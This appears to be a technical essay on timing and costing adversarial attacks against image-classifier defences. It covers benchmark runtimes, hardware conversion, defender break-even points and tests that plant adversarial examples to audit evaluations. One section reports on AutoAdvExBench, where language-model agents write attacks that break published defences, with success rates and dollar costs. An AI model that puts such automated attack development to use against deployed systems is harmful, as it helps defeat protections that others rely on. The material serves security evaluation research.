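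A GPU's memory can limit which attacks are possible, and it also affects their speed. A card that can hold all of a purifier's intermediate results doesn't need gradient checkpointing, so an attack with exact gradients speeds up more than it would from the card's arithmetic rate alone.

Even a card's name can be ambiguous. Before releasing the TITAN Xp, NVIDIA sold two different cards as the TITAN X, with peak speeds of 6.1 and 11 TFLOPS according to AnandTech. PC Perspective notes that people were already calling the second one the "Titan XP". NVIDIA also lists three versions of the V100, with 32-bit peak speeds from 14 to 16.4 TFLOPS.

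### Batch size, software and utilisation

Times also vary widely on a single type of card. *AttackBench* timed its attacks on 16 GB V100s in a shared cluster. The table gives its times for the AdvLib library's version of PGD against five CIFAR-10 classifiers under an ℓ2 bound. Every run used 996 to 1,000 forward passes and 986 to 990 backward passes per image.

| Classifier | Seconds |
|---|---|
| C1: undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 260.3 |
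| C2: certified defence | 3.0 |
| C3: adversarial training meant to generalise to unseen attacks | 37.4 |
| C4: defence that masks its gradients | 44.6 |
| C5: adversarial training with augmented data | 274.3 |

The longest time is 91 times the shortest, presumably because the networks differ so much in size.

*AttackBench* calls these total runtimes and uses the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, but the times are too short to cover that many. A WideResNet-28-10 needs about 5.2 billion multiplications and as many additions to classify one CIFAR-10 image, and a backward pass needs at least as many again, so a thousand steps take about 21 trillion operations per image. For 10,000 images, a V100 would need 3.7 hours at its 32-bit peak, or 28 minutes at its tensor peak, but the reported time is 260 seconds. The benchmark processed CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, and one batch would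 take 170 seconds at the 32-bit peak. The times are therefore probably per batch, with the card running at about 65% of that peak.

Batch size changes the time per image. With one image per batch, *AttackBench* reports 10.0 seconds for PGD under an ℓ∞ bound. With the same number of passes, a batch of 128 took 281.8 seconds on C5, or 2.2 seconds per image. If both figures are for C5, attacking images one at a time uses 4.5 times as much GPU time per image. A single image uses only about 13% of the card's peak arithmetic capacity, and the rest goes unused while the card is idle between instructions.

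Software matters even more, and the choice of library alone can change GPU-hours about ninefold. On C3 under an ℓ∞ bound, PGD took 37.1 seconds in AdvLib, 202.6 in Foolbox, 284.6 in TorchAttacks and 326.2 in ART, with almost the same number of passes. The likely cause is that the benchmark searches for the smallest bound at which the attack succeeds on each image, and only AdvLib lets every image in a batch have its own bound, so the other libraries presumably had to process images in smaller groups. FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest change directly and needs no such search, took between 37.7 and 38.5 seconds in all three implementations tested.

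### Rerunning the attacks, or timing a reference

The most reliable way to compare two attack times is to rerun both attacks on one machine, with the same library, precision and batch size. The remaining error is ordinary variation between runs, which can be measured by timing each attack several times. *AttackBench* treats runtimes as comparable only when measured on the same hardware architecture.

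The resulting ratio still applies only to that machine. Suppose two attacks take equally long on a TITAN Xp, one limited by memory bandwidth and the other by arithmetic speed. On an H100, the first could run about 6 times as fast and the second, using TF32, up to 41 times as fast. The second attack could then be nearly seven times as fast as the first, with no change to either program.

If one attack's code is unavailable, an evaluator can time a shared reference model on both machines. With T for the attack's time and r for the reference model's time, on machines A and B,

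T_B ≈ T_A × r_B / r_A.

Converting times by the ratio of a reference workload's speeds on the two cards accounts for clock speed, memory and much of the software at once, provided the reference uses the card in the same way as the attack. A poor choice of reference can cause a large error. The TITAN RTX has 4,608 cores at 1.77 GHz, which gives a 32-bit peak of 16.3 TFLOPS, 1.3 times that of the TITAN Xp. NVIDIA advertises it as four times as fast for training neural networks, presumably because training can use its tensor cores. An evaluator who used training as the reference would divide a TITAN Xp time by four. An attack in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic might run only 1.3 times as fast on the TITAN RTX, so the converted time would be about a third of the time the attack actually takes on that card.

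The best reference for comparing times is usually the defence itself, run at the same batch size and precision as the attack. Its designers often publish how long it takes to classify an image. The attack-to-defence ratio is the compute for one attack attempt divided by the compute for one defended prediction. It needs no conversion between cards if both times were measured on the same card.

### Counting gradient evaluations

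The number of gradient evaluations in an attack doesn't depend on the GPU, so an evaluator can estimate the attack's running time on any machine by multiplying that number by the time one evaluation takes there. *AttackBench* uses a count like this as its budget, allowing each attack 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which is 1,000 steps for most attacks.

A wrapper around the classifier counts every pass, so researchers can test an attack without rewriting it. Once the attack has used up its budget for an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can make no further progress on that image. The benchmark keeps the best adversarial example found up to then, even if the attack would have returned a worse one from its last step.

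Limiting steps instead would favour some attacks, because a step can involve several passes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short paper based on the benchmark, lists three common faults in robustness tests: mismatched models or metrics, unverified attack code, and uneven compute budgets. It warns that an attack can look better merely because it restarts or tunes itself more often, and that people may then deploy a classifier that a stronger attack would break.

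The benchmark scores each attack by its optimality. For every size of bound ε, it records the share of images still classified correctly, up to the bound ε₀ at which the best known attack has broken them all. If ρ is the accuracy before any attack, A the area under this attack's curve and A* the area under the curve for all tested attacks combined, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The formula does not include time, so researchers with different hardware can add results to the same ranking.

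Giving each attack the same number of passes exposed problems that an unlimited budget would have hidden. Under an ℓ1 bound on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the version in ART scored 26%. ART's version defaulted to five random starts instead of one, so it used its passes on restarts before it could try smaller bounds. Cinà and colleagues advise evaluators to inspect library code before relying on it.

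PGD and APGD need a bound in advance, so the benchmark runs them ten times per image with different bounds, at about 100 steps each. This matters for time-to-N because someone attacking at a fixed bound of 8/255 doesn't need the repeated runs. A single 100-step run would take roughly a tenth of the time in the tables, and a 1,000-step run would search far more thoroughly for the same compute.

The same number of passes can take very different amounts of compute, as the 91-fold range between C2 and C5 shows. But counting forward and backward passes equally introduces little error. On C3, the FAB attack made 363 forward and 1,629 backward passes in 39.2 seconds, while PGD made 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes in 37.1 seconds. If both attacks spent nearly all their time in the network, a backward pass took about 1.2 times as long as a forward pass.

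Work outside the network is harder to spot. On C2, ART's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack took 392.2 seconds under an ℓ∞ bound, 140 times as long as AdvLib's PGD, though it made slightly fewer passes through the network. Some of that time may have come after the budget ran out, since the wrapper lets the attack keep running. The benchmark's count leaves out both work outside the network and work done after the budget runs out.

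For diffusion purifiers, one forward pass can include an entire purification. A DiffPure prediction on CIFAR-10 takes 100 denoising steps, and an attack that averages 20 random draws uses 40 passes per attack step, so a budget of 2,000 passes would allow only 50 attack steps. Those 50 would take far more compute than 1,000 attack steps on the static model. *AttackBench* includes no diffusion purifiers, so this problem doesn't affect its published ranking, but anyone who applies its budget to a purifier has to decide whether to count purifications or network calls.

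The benchmark's results for individual classifiers give a more accurate time per pass than its summary table, which puts pass counts averaged over all five CIFAR-10 classifiers beside times from C5 alone. For VFGA, an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, the summary table lists 388 forward passes and 106.2 seconds. The attack used 768 forward passes on C5, so dividing the table's time by its pass count gives almost twice the true time per forward pass.

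### Counting arithmetic operations

A count of floating-point operations accounts for differences in network size, because a pass through a large network takes more operations than a pass through a small one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare attacks on language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. It expresses the compute for an attack as a fraction of the model's pretraining compute, which shows whether larger models are harder to attack in proportion to their pretraining, as neither hours nor passes would.

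Operation counts are usually estimated from a formula, and the formula or its code can be wrong. Howe and colleagues found a bug in their estimation code and had to correct the horizontal axes of some plots by hand. An evaluator can catch large errors by checking that the measured time is no shorter than the operation count divided by the card's peak rate, since no card can exceed its peak. The same kind of check ruled out 10,000 images for the V100 times.

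Converting operations into hours adds a second error, because the evaluator has to guess what fraction of its peak speed the GPU reached. The same arithmetic on a V100 ran at about 65% of peak in batches of 128 and about 13% one image at a time. An evaluator who assumed 65% for an attack that ran at 13% would underestimate the time by a factor of five. The operation count also omits data movement, which takes most of the time in steps that do little arithmetic.

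### Ten hours on a TITAN Xp, converted

The PixelDefend figure allows a conversion by reference model, because Song and colleagues timed the defence on the same card as the attack. Ten hours for 100 attempts is 360 seconds each. The card purified 3.6 images per second, so one attempt took as long as

360 × 3.6 = 1,296 purifications.

The classifier adds little to the time a prediction takes, so the attack-to-defence ratio is about 1,300. A thorough attack on an undefended classifier, such as 1,000-step PGD, takes about 2,000 passes, which is the work of roughly 2,000 predictions. Relative to the work of one prediction, the attack on PixelDefend therefore took less computation than the PGD attack. It took six minutes per image mainly because PixelDefend is slow.

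The ratio is only approximate, because Song and colleagues purified images with a fast method that reuses PixelCNN's stored intermediate results, whereas the attack unrolled the whole purifier. If they used their general setting of ten steps, each attack step took 36 seconds, as long as 130 purifications. BPDA would avoid most of this time because it runs the purifier only in the forward pass.

At 3.6 purifications per second, running BPDA on 100 images would take about 46 minutes on the same TITAN Xp with 100 steps per image, or 7.7 hours with 1,000 steps. These are only estimates, since Athalye and colleagues published no running time, but they suggest that the successful attack needed no more computing than the failed one.

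Without a reference time on a newer card, a reader might scale the ten hours by peak rate. The table shows the results for an H100 and a Rubin GPU, using each rate that could plausibly apply.

| Rate used for scaling | H100: speed-up | H100: time for 100 attempts | Rubin: speed-up | Rubin: time for 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit peak | 5.5× | 1 hour 49 minutes | 10.7× | 56 minutes |
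| Memory bandwidth | 6.1× | 1 hour 38 minutes | 40× | 15 minutes |
| TF32 tensor peak | 41× | 15 minutes | 165× | 4 minutes |
| 16-bit tensor peak | 81× | 7 minutes | 329× | 2 minutes |

The estimates for the H100 alone differ by a factor of 15, and the true time could be longer than any of them. Each of PixelDefend's 3,072 decisions is a small computation that can't start until the previous one finishes. If the attack spent most of its time starting these computations, as single-image attacks on a V100 appear to, a card with more arithmetic capacity would speed it up very little. The range for an H100 therefore runs from 7 minutes to almost the original ten hours. Timing the purifier on an H100 for a minute would narrow this range far more than any specification sheet could.

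### Rental price

Converting GPU-hours into money gives the figure that matters to an attacker who needs thousands of images, but it adds market prices to the sources of error above. A card that costs q times as much per hour is cheaper to use only if it runs the attack more than q times as fast. If a newer card rented for twice as much and ran the attack five times as fast, each success would cost 60% less.

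A price should therefore be given with its date and the exact card used. NVIDIA cites April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which the open language model GPT-OSS-120B produced a million tokens for about $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200, a later card. The 4.5-fold saving comes partly from differences other than hardware, since the two cards ran different software and the H100 delivered 66 tokens per second to each user against the B200's 55. The figure also doesn't carry over to attacks on image classifiers, which use a card differently. But it shows that the cost of a fixed piece of work can fall severalfold between generations of cards, and the cost of breaking an unchanged defence can fall with it.

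Calculating the cost from a card's purchase price gives yet another figure. The TITAN Xp cost $1,200 in April 2017. Spread over three years of continuous use, that is less than five cents an hour, so Song and colleagues' ten hours come to about 46 cents before electricity. If the card were idle 90% of the time, each hour of use would cost ten times as much. An evaluator who publishes a price should also give the GPU-hours.

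### Published attack times side by side

The table sets out six published times with what a reader would still need in order to compare them.

| Source and attack | Hardware | Time | Images and outcome | Missing for a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: BIM on PixelDefend | One TITAN Xp | About 10 hours | 100 attempts, no successes | Steps, bound, choice of images, stopping rule |
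| Qiu and colleagues: crude attack on their own defence | Four GTX 1080 Ti | 19 hours 54 minutes | 100 images, 90 successes | Whether all four cards were busy throughout |
| Croce, Rauber and Hein: linear-region attack on an undefended classifier | One GPU | 150 hours | 500 images, 397 broken | When each image first broke within the bound |
| Lee and Kim: PGD with EOT on a diffusion purifier | One A100 | Almost 10 days (estimate) | 512 images in the test set | Whether the estimate covers one run; successes in that run |
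| Kurakin and colleagues: winning attack in the 2017 contest | One Tesla K80 | 423 seconds (median) | 100 images per batch; score of 0.782 over all defences | Successes against any one defence; time without the contest's limit |
| *AttackBench*: PGD on classifier C1 | One V100, 16 GB | 260 seconds | Probably 128 images, all broken with no fixed bound | Number of images; time at a fixed bound |

The first two rows come closest to sharing hardware. The GTX 1080 Ti and the TITAN Xp use the same generation of chip, and AnandTech lists their peaks as 11.3 and 12.1 TFLOPS. If Qiu and colleagues kept all four of their cards busy, their 80 GPU-hours convert to about 75 on a TITAN Xp by peak rate, or 71 by memory bandwidth. If their program kept only one card busy at a time, the 80 GPU-hours fall to 20, a far larger change than converting between cards makes. The comparison is also harder because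 Qiu and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs and aimed for one particular wrong label. Meyers and colleagues instead made the graphics card a variable in their survival models, which requires running the same attack on several cards.

GPU-hours are much easier to convert to other hardware later if the evaluator also publishes the full model name and number of the cards, the precision, the batch size, the library and its version, the passes per attempt, and the time for one defended prediction under the same conditions. Measuring the prediction time takes a few minutes, and it lets anyone who can run the defence estimate the attack's time on their own machine.

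## Costs that attack time leaves out

The time for one defended prediction also indicates how much compute the defence needs. The defender has to process every image that arrives, because nobody knows in advance which ones are adversarial, whereas an attacker runs the attack only on chosen images. A time-to-N leaves out the defender's compute and the one-off work of devising and debugging the attack, which can take weeks before the first timed run.

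### The defender's break-even point

Let s be the compute for one prediction by the static model and d the compute for one defended prediction. The defence then adds d − s to every prediction. If an attempt takes compute c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs N · c / p on average for N successes. The defender's extra compute over M ordinary predictions equals the attacker's total when

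M · (d − s) = N · c / p.

The attack-to-defence ratio is R = c / d. Substituting R · d for c and solving for M gives the break-even point:

M* = (N · R / p) · d / (d − s).

If the defence is 100 times slower than the static model, the last factor is 100/99, so M* is very nearly N · R / p.

In an invented example, the static model takes 1 GPU-millisecond per image, and a purifier raises this to 100. Each attack attempt on the purified model takes 150 GPU-seconds and half of them succeed, so an attacker who wants 100 adversarial images needs about 200 attempts, which take 8.3 GPU-hours. The purifier adds 99 GPU-milliseconds to each prediction, so the defender has used 8.3 extra GPU-hours after about 303,000 predictions. A service that classifies a million images a day makes that many predictions in a little over seven hours. Over the whole day it uses 27.5 extra GPU-hours, enough for an attacker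 to make 330 adversarial images.

Now suppose the designers change only the purifier's speed, so that R and p stay the same.

| Time per defended prediction | Time-to-100 | Break-even point | Defender's extra compute per million predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 50 GPU-minutes | 333,000 predictions | 2.5 GPU-hours |
| 100 milliseconds | 8.3 GPU-hours | 303,000 predictions | 27.5 GPU-hours |
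| 1 second | 83.3 GPU-hours | 300,000 predictions | 277.5 GPU-hours |

The slowest purifier is a hundred times stronger than the fastest when judged by attack time, but the defender's extra compute rises slightly faster than the attacker's, and the break-even point comes a little sooner.

Dividing N by M* gives the number of ordinary predictions per successful adversarial image at the break-even point. With the 100-millisecond purifier, the attacker uses more compute than the defender only if at least one successful adversarial image arrives for every 3,030 ordinary predictions. Most services probably see far fewer adversarial images than that. An attacker with a generator or a universal perturbation has a much smaller c, so the required share of adversarial images is even higher.

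A defender may still find it worthwhile to spend more than the attacker. At $2 per GPU-hour, the service in the example pays $55 a day for purification, which is worthwhile if it prevents more than $55 of damage a day. Attack time matters to that decision only if it deters attackers. The defender therefore needs an estimate of how many successful attacks the purifier prevents, which a time-to-100 doesn't provide.

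### Can slowness work in the defender's favour?

Croce and colleagues studied nine defences that were 2 to 518 times slower than their static models, and they doubt that anyone could use such slow classifiers in practice. But they also suggest that the slowness could become an advantage if the defender's extra computation "can impose even more computation on the attacker".

For a single attacked image, this is true of almost any slow defence. A gradient attack runs the defence hundreds of times, so one extra second of purification can add many minutes to an attempt. The defender, however, also pays that extra second on all the images nobody attacked. Write c₀ and p₀ for the attack on the static model and c₁ and p₁ for the attack on the defence. Over a whole deployment, the defence imposes more extra compute on attackers than on the defender if

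N · (c₁/p₁ − c₀/p₀) > M · (d − s).

Whether this holds depends on how common attacks are, which a designer usually can't know. A designer can check a different condition, that the compute per success grows by a larger factor than the compute per prediction:

(c₁/p₁) / (c₀/p₀) > d / s.

This is the same as requiring R/p to be higher for the defence than for the static model. A purifier that only makes every pass slower multiplies both sides equally, so it fails the test. Randomness can help. If the attacker has to average 20 draws at each step while the defender makes one prediction, R rises twentyfold. Making adversarial examples rarer also helps, because it lowers p.

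HD, which takes 20 gradient steps on each input, shows how the test can fail. One HD prediction takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes, while the static model takes one forward pass. Croce and colleagues attacked a version shortened to five steps, using 1,000 gradient evaluations per image. With BPDA, each evaluation takes about 12 passes, so an attempt takes about 12,000 passes. The attack's five runs of 50 steps would take 500 passes on the static model, which needs no averaging over random draws. If every pass takes the same compute, HD multiplies the defender's compute by 41 and the attacker's by 24, so the ratio of attack to defence compute falls from 500 to about 290. Robust accuracy was 61% with HD and 63% without it, so HD didn't compensate by making attacks fail more often.

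The test result depends on which attack supplies c₁ and p₁. A transfer attack from the static model needs the defence only for a final check, so c₁ is hardly larger than c₀ however slow the defence is. By contrast, the first attack on PixelDefend never succeeded, so its measured R/p is infinite, as if the defence imposed unlimited work on attackers.

### Paying for robustness during training

A defender can also use the extra compute in advance, through adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples. This doesn't slow predictions, so the extra compute doesn't grow with the number of images classified, but it can still be large. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that one large CIFAR-10 classifier takes more than 16 days to train on four V100s, or at least 1,536 GPU-hours. The service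 in the example would use that much on purification in 56 days, assuming its GPU-hours were also on V100s. After that, adversarial training would have used less compute in total, but the better choice would also depend on how robust each defence was.

For language models trained as classifiers, Howe and colleagues measure how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate and plot it against the compute used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A line of slope b on this plot means that doubling the training compute multiplies the attack compute needed by 2ᵇ. If the slope were 1, the success rate would stay at 2% when attacker and defender both doubled their compute.

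For the Pythia family of models, tested on detecting spam, the slope was below 1 at every size. With a slope of 0.5, if a defender doubled the training compute, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much compute. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The lines for larger models started from a better position for the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested, and their larger models also needed more compute to reach a given level of robustness.

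The slope describes how the attacker's and defender's compute grow, but a defender also needs to know how large the amounts are. Another of their results gives a rough idea. Before adversarial training, an attempt using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time on the spam task. After adversarial training that used ten millionths, the same attempt succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The attacker's compute per success therefore rose from about two millionths of pretraining compute to more than ten. After two successes, the attacker's extra compute exceeds all the compute the defender used for adversarial training.

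This is far better for the defender than the invented purifier, mainly because the defender spends the compute only once. It is consistent with the slopes below 1 if the early rounds of training are effective and need little compute, and later rounds gain less. But the calculation assumes that the attacker keeps running the same attack for the same length of time, and a better attack could undo much of the gain.

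Debenedetti and colleagues measure something different. Howe and colleagues fix the success rate and ask how much attack compute it takes, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues fix the attack, AutoAttack, and ask how much accuracy the training buys. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours, and fitted a curve to the best robust accuracy at each level of training compute:

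robust accuracy = 50.86 × (training compute)^0.01.

Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023 (10^0.01), which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Training details had a larger effect. When Debenedetti and colleagues followed the published recipe for a classifier with a robust accuracy of 63.6%, theirs reached only 59.9%, and they couldn't find the reason. Extra compute helped more when a million synthetic images were added to the training data.

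Their curve can't show whether a longer training run makes attacks slower. Two classifiers with 60% robust accuracy may take very different amounts of compute to attack on the remaining 40% of images. To find out, someone would have to time attacks on classifiers trained with different budgets, as Howe and colleagues did for language models.

### What it costs to devise an attack

Let F be the development cost. An attacker who needs N images pays

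total cost = F + N · c / p.

F covers getting the defence to run, finding out why its gradients fail, writing a substitute for the part responsible, and trying different settings. Much of this is a person's time, so the two terms can only be added if both are expressed in money.

Suppose a researcher spends 80 hours on an attack, at $100 an hour, and uses 200 GPU-hours for trial runs, at $2 each. The fixed cost, F, is then $8,400. The crude attack on Qiu and colleagues' defence takes 0.9 GPU-hours per success, so 100 successful images cost another $180. This running cost is the only part that time-to-100 measures, and it is 2% of the total. It equals F only after about 4,700 images.

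If the researcher publishes the working program, the next attacker might spend only two hours adapting it. That would cut the cost of the first 100 images from $8,580 to $380, but the time-to-100 would still be 90 GPU-hours. A published attack time therefore can't show whether the attack requires a specialist or can be carried out by anyone who can download the program.

A slow defence also makes F larger, because every trial run takes longer. Lee and Kim estimate almost ten days per experiment, so ten rounds of adjustment would occupy an A100 for more than three months. Croce and colleagues had to process images in batches of 50 instead of 512 to attack contrastive purification on a single V100, and they warn that this change may have weakened the defence. These compute demands hinder honest evaluation as well as attackers. A slow defence's published accuracy may survive simply because few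 people have had time to challenge it.

An attacker can also spend more on development to make each success cheaper. Cutting the GPU-hours per success from 0.9 to 0.1 would save $160 over 100 images, which is less than two hours of the researcher's pay, but $160,000 over 100,000 images. Someone who needs only a few images, or an evaluator who wants only a number for a paper, may sensibly stay with a crude attack. Their GPU-hours then partly reflect how little they spent on development.

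Much of the work counted in F has often been done before a new defence appears. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so attack papers look for weaknesses that many defences share. The attack papers it lists as examples each broke between eight and thirteen defences. BPDA came from one of them, and attackers have reused it since. This reuse is a good reason to accept the "infinitely thorough" adversary of the 2019 evaluation guidelines, because only one person has to be that thorough if the result is public.

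### Agents that write attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do the development work themselves. The benchmark contains 75 implementations of image defences, of which 51 are research code from 46 papers. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose designers rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse. Carlini and colleagues call these 24 "CTF-like", after the capture-the-flag puzzles that security specialists use for practice.

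The team shortlisted 211 papers with public code but could reproduce only 46. Most of the others still didn't run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. A human attacker would have to do the same work, and those hours would count towards F.

For each defence, an agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) receives the source code, a working forward pass, a bound and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the bound, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered ones. Carlini and colleagues set no limit on failed attempts, running time or compute, but they strongly encourage people to report all three so that readers can see which attacks needed more of them.

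The team's own agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends this to an attack with many steps. Running it on all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one GPU, or about 19 to 45 minutes per defence. The cost ranged from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, or $38 to $281 for all 75. These amounts depend on the language model, so they are probably model fees and exclude the GPU.

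The table combines results from the March 2025 version with those that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the table, an ensemble is made up of several agents.

| Agent | Version | Research code broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March | 21% | 54% |
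| Claude Opus 4 | ICML | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble | ICML | 37% | 87% |

The March text counts six research defences broken by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although a figure caption says nine. The 51 attempts cost $26 in total, or $4.34 per defence broken if the count is six. That is far less than the invented $8,400, but it's an average over the defences that were easiest for this agent to break, and it leaves out the cost of designing the agent. Without that design work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 broke nothing when they were just given the code and the paper and asked for an attack, even with eight tries. When they could run the code and correct their errors, the best of them broke three.

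Much of the difficulty came before any attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. It found a useful single gradient step for 13 and completed an attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in it. When a defence masked its gradients in a way that defeated the multi-step attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix.

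People have also attacked some of these defences, so their results can be compared directly with the agents'. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced self-supervised purification to 6.4% accuracy, not far from the 3.7% that Croce and colleagues measured. But no agent in the March version noticeably lowered the accuracy of ADP, which Croce and colleagues had reduced to 33.7%. The agents' lowest accuracy for Ensemble Everything Everywhere was 83.7%, compared with about 11% in the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Timing the agents' attacks on these last two defences would have measured only how long they spent on failed attempts.

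The percentages also understate what the agents achieved. Several of the 51 implementations are adversarially trained classifiers that keep more than half their accuracy under every known attack, so nobody could break them by this rule. GPT-4o reduced the anti-adversary defence to 65.3% accuracy, about as low as Croce and colleagues got it, but this still counts as a failure on the benchmark.

All these results come from models released by mid-2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The 37% is therefore best treated as a minimum for what current agents can break, and the dollar figures indicate how little an automated attempt cost even then.

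The benchmark gives mixed evidence on how much a published attack helps. For some defences that already had published breaks, Carlini and colleagues tried giving the model the relevant attack paper. The success rate hardly changed, which they took to mean that the models weren't yet good enough to use the information. Working code may be more useful than a description. According to *Claudini* (2026), newer agents developing attacks on language models did far better starting with a library of published attack programs than with a single one. Carlini and colleagues also published their agents' logs online in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, where a later attacker can see what each agent tried on a given defence.

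Evaluators rarely record F, but they could easily estimate it roughly from the hours people spent on the attack, the GPU-hours used for trial runs and any language-model fees. If the attack's code is public, a reader can leave out most of F when estimating what the next attacker would spend.

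## What a measured time can prove

Designers who publish an attack time usually want readers to conclude that no attacker could do much better. A measurement can't show that by itself. Write T(a, N) for the time-to-N of an attack a on fixed hardware and a fixed set of images, and T*(N) for the shortest time-to-N of any possible attack, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If attack a succeeds, then

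T*(N) ≤ T(a, N).

The measured time is an upper bound on the shortest possible time, T*(N). A claim of security needs a lower bound, a number of GPU-hours that T*(N) can't fall below.

An upper limit may be correct but far above the time an attacker needs. The three timed attacks on DiffPure imply times-to-100 of about 2,300, 58 and 18 hours, and all three are correct upper limits. A designer who had run only the slowest attack could truthfully have reported an upper limit of 2,300 hours.

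A failed attack sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on T*. Song and colleagues' ten-hour attack on PixelDefend failed, but another attack might succeed in a minute, or every attack might fail. A failure is evidence that the defence is strong only if there is good reason to think the attack would have found adversarial examples if they existed.

A single attack that breaks a defence in an hour proves that it can be broken in that time, but proving that it can't be would require ruling out every possible attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) therefore compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding one mistake, without showing that the theorem is false. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a similar way to reject an evaluation without having to break the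 defence.

### Planting adversarial examples

Their test alters the defended model so that every tested image has an adversarial example within the bound, then checks whether the original attack finds one. The steps below are for a classifier whose last layer is linear, as in most image networks.

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the bound and some exactly on its edge.
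2. Run all these points through the defended model up to its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the features of the inner points, including the original image, from those of the edge points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Attach the new layer to the unchanged rest of the model. Every edge point is now an adversarial example for the original image.
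5. Run the original attack on this modified model and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
6. Try about as many random points within the bound as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The random search in step 6 shows how hard the test was. An attack that does no better than that search hasn't demonstrated anything, even if its score is high.

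Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. One of the remaining two was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored 0.04. The evaluation code had let some of the model's layers change during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

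The other was a defence that tries to detect and reject adversarial images. A successful attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector, but the original attack ignored the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test, one with planted examples that the detector accepts and one with examples that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should do badly on at least one of them. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

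Before breaking Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on it, and the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. The defence's designers had used AutoAttack and shown that attacks on the model produced recognisable features of the target class, as attacks on robust models often do. Neither showed that the defence was masking its gradients. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Averaging over the defence's random choices partly smoothed it.

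The first attack on PixelDefend returned its images unchanged. It would have scored zero, because an unchanged image always falls on the inner side of the new last layer.

When the test is applied to a published attack time, it should use the same number of steps, restarts and random draws as the timed run. If the attack misses planted examples with that much compute, its failure to break the real defence is very little evidence that the defence is strong. Evaluators could also record how long the attack takes to find the planted examples. Six hours without success on the real defence is more informative if the attack finds most planted examples within two minutes than if it takes five hours to find most of them.

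The test gets easier with more planted edge points and harder when the new layer is trained on more inner points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random search. They tried three attacks on one defence, which left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they made the planted examples harder to find, the test scores of the two weaker attacks dropped, while the strongest attack's score stayed at 1.0.

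A good score doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation, since two flawed evaluations passed the test. One had a working attack but gave it the classifier's predicted labels instead of the correct ones, so on images that the classifier had already mislabelled, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this error because its modified classifier always starts with the right answer. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, because random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

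A low score doesn't invalidate a successful attack. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences still failed the test. Their times remain valid upper limits because they produced real adversarial examples, but their low scores suggest that better attacks may exist.

### Planting weak points during training

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant examples before training to find a defence's weakest inputs. They choose training images close to a boundary between two classes and replace each label with the most likely wrong one. After training, they keep the images whose wrong label the model has learned and run an attack that tries to make the model predict the correct label.

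A test of the method on CIFAR-10 used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, with 1% of the training labels altered. A 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, but on only 36.82% of ordinary images. If attempts on both take equally long, the attack needs about two and a half times as much GPU time per success on ordinary images, so the same model and kind of attack give two different upper limits.

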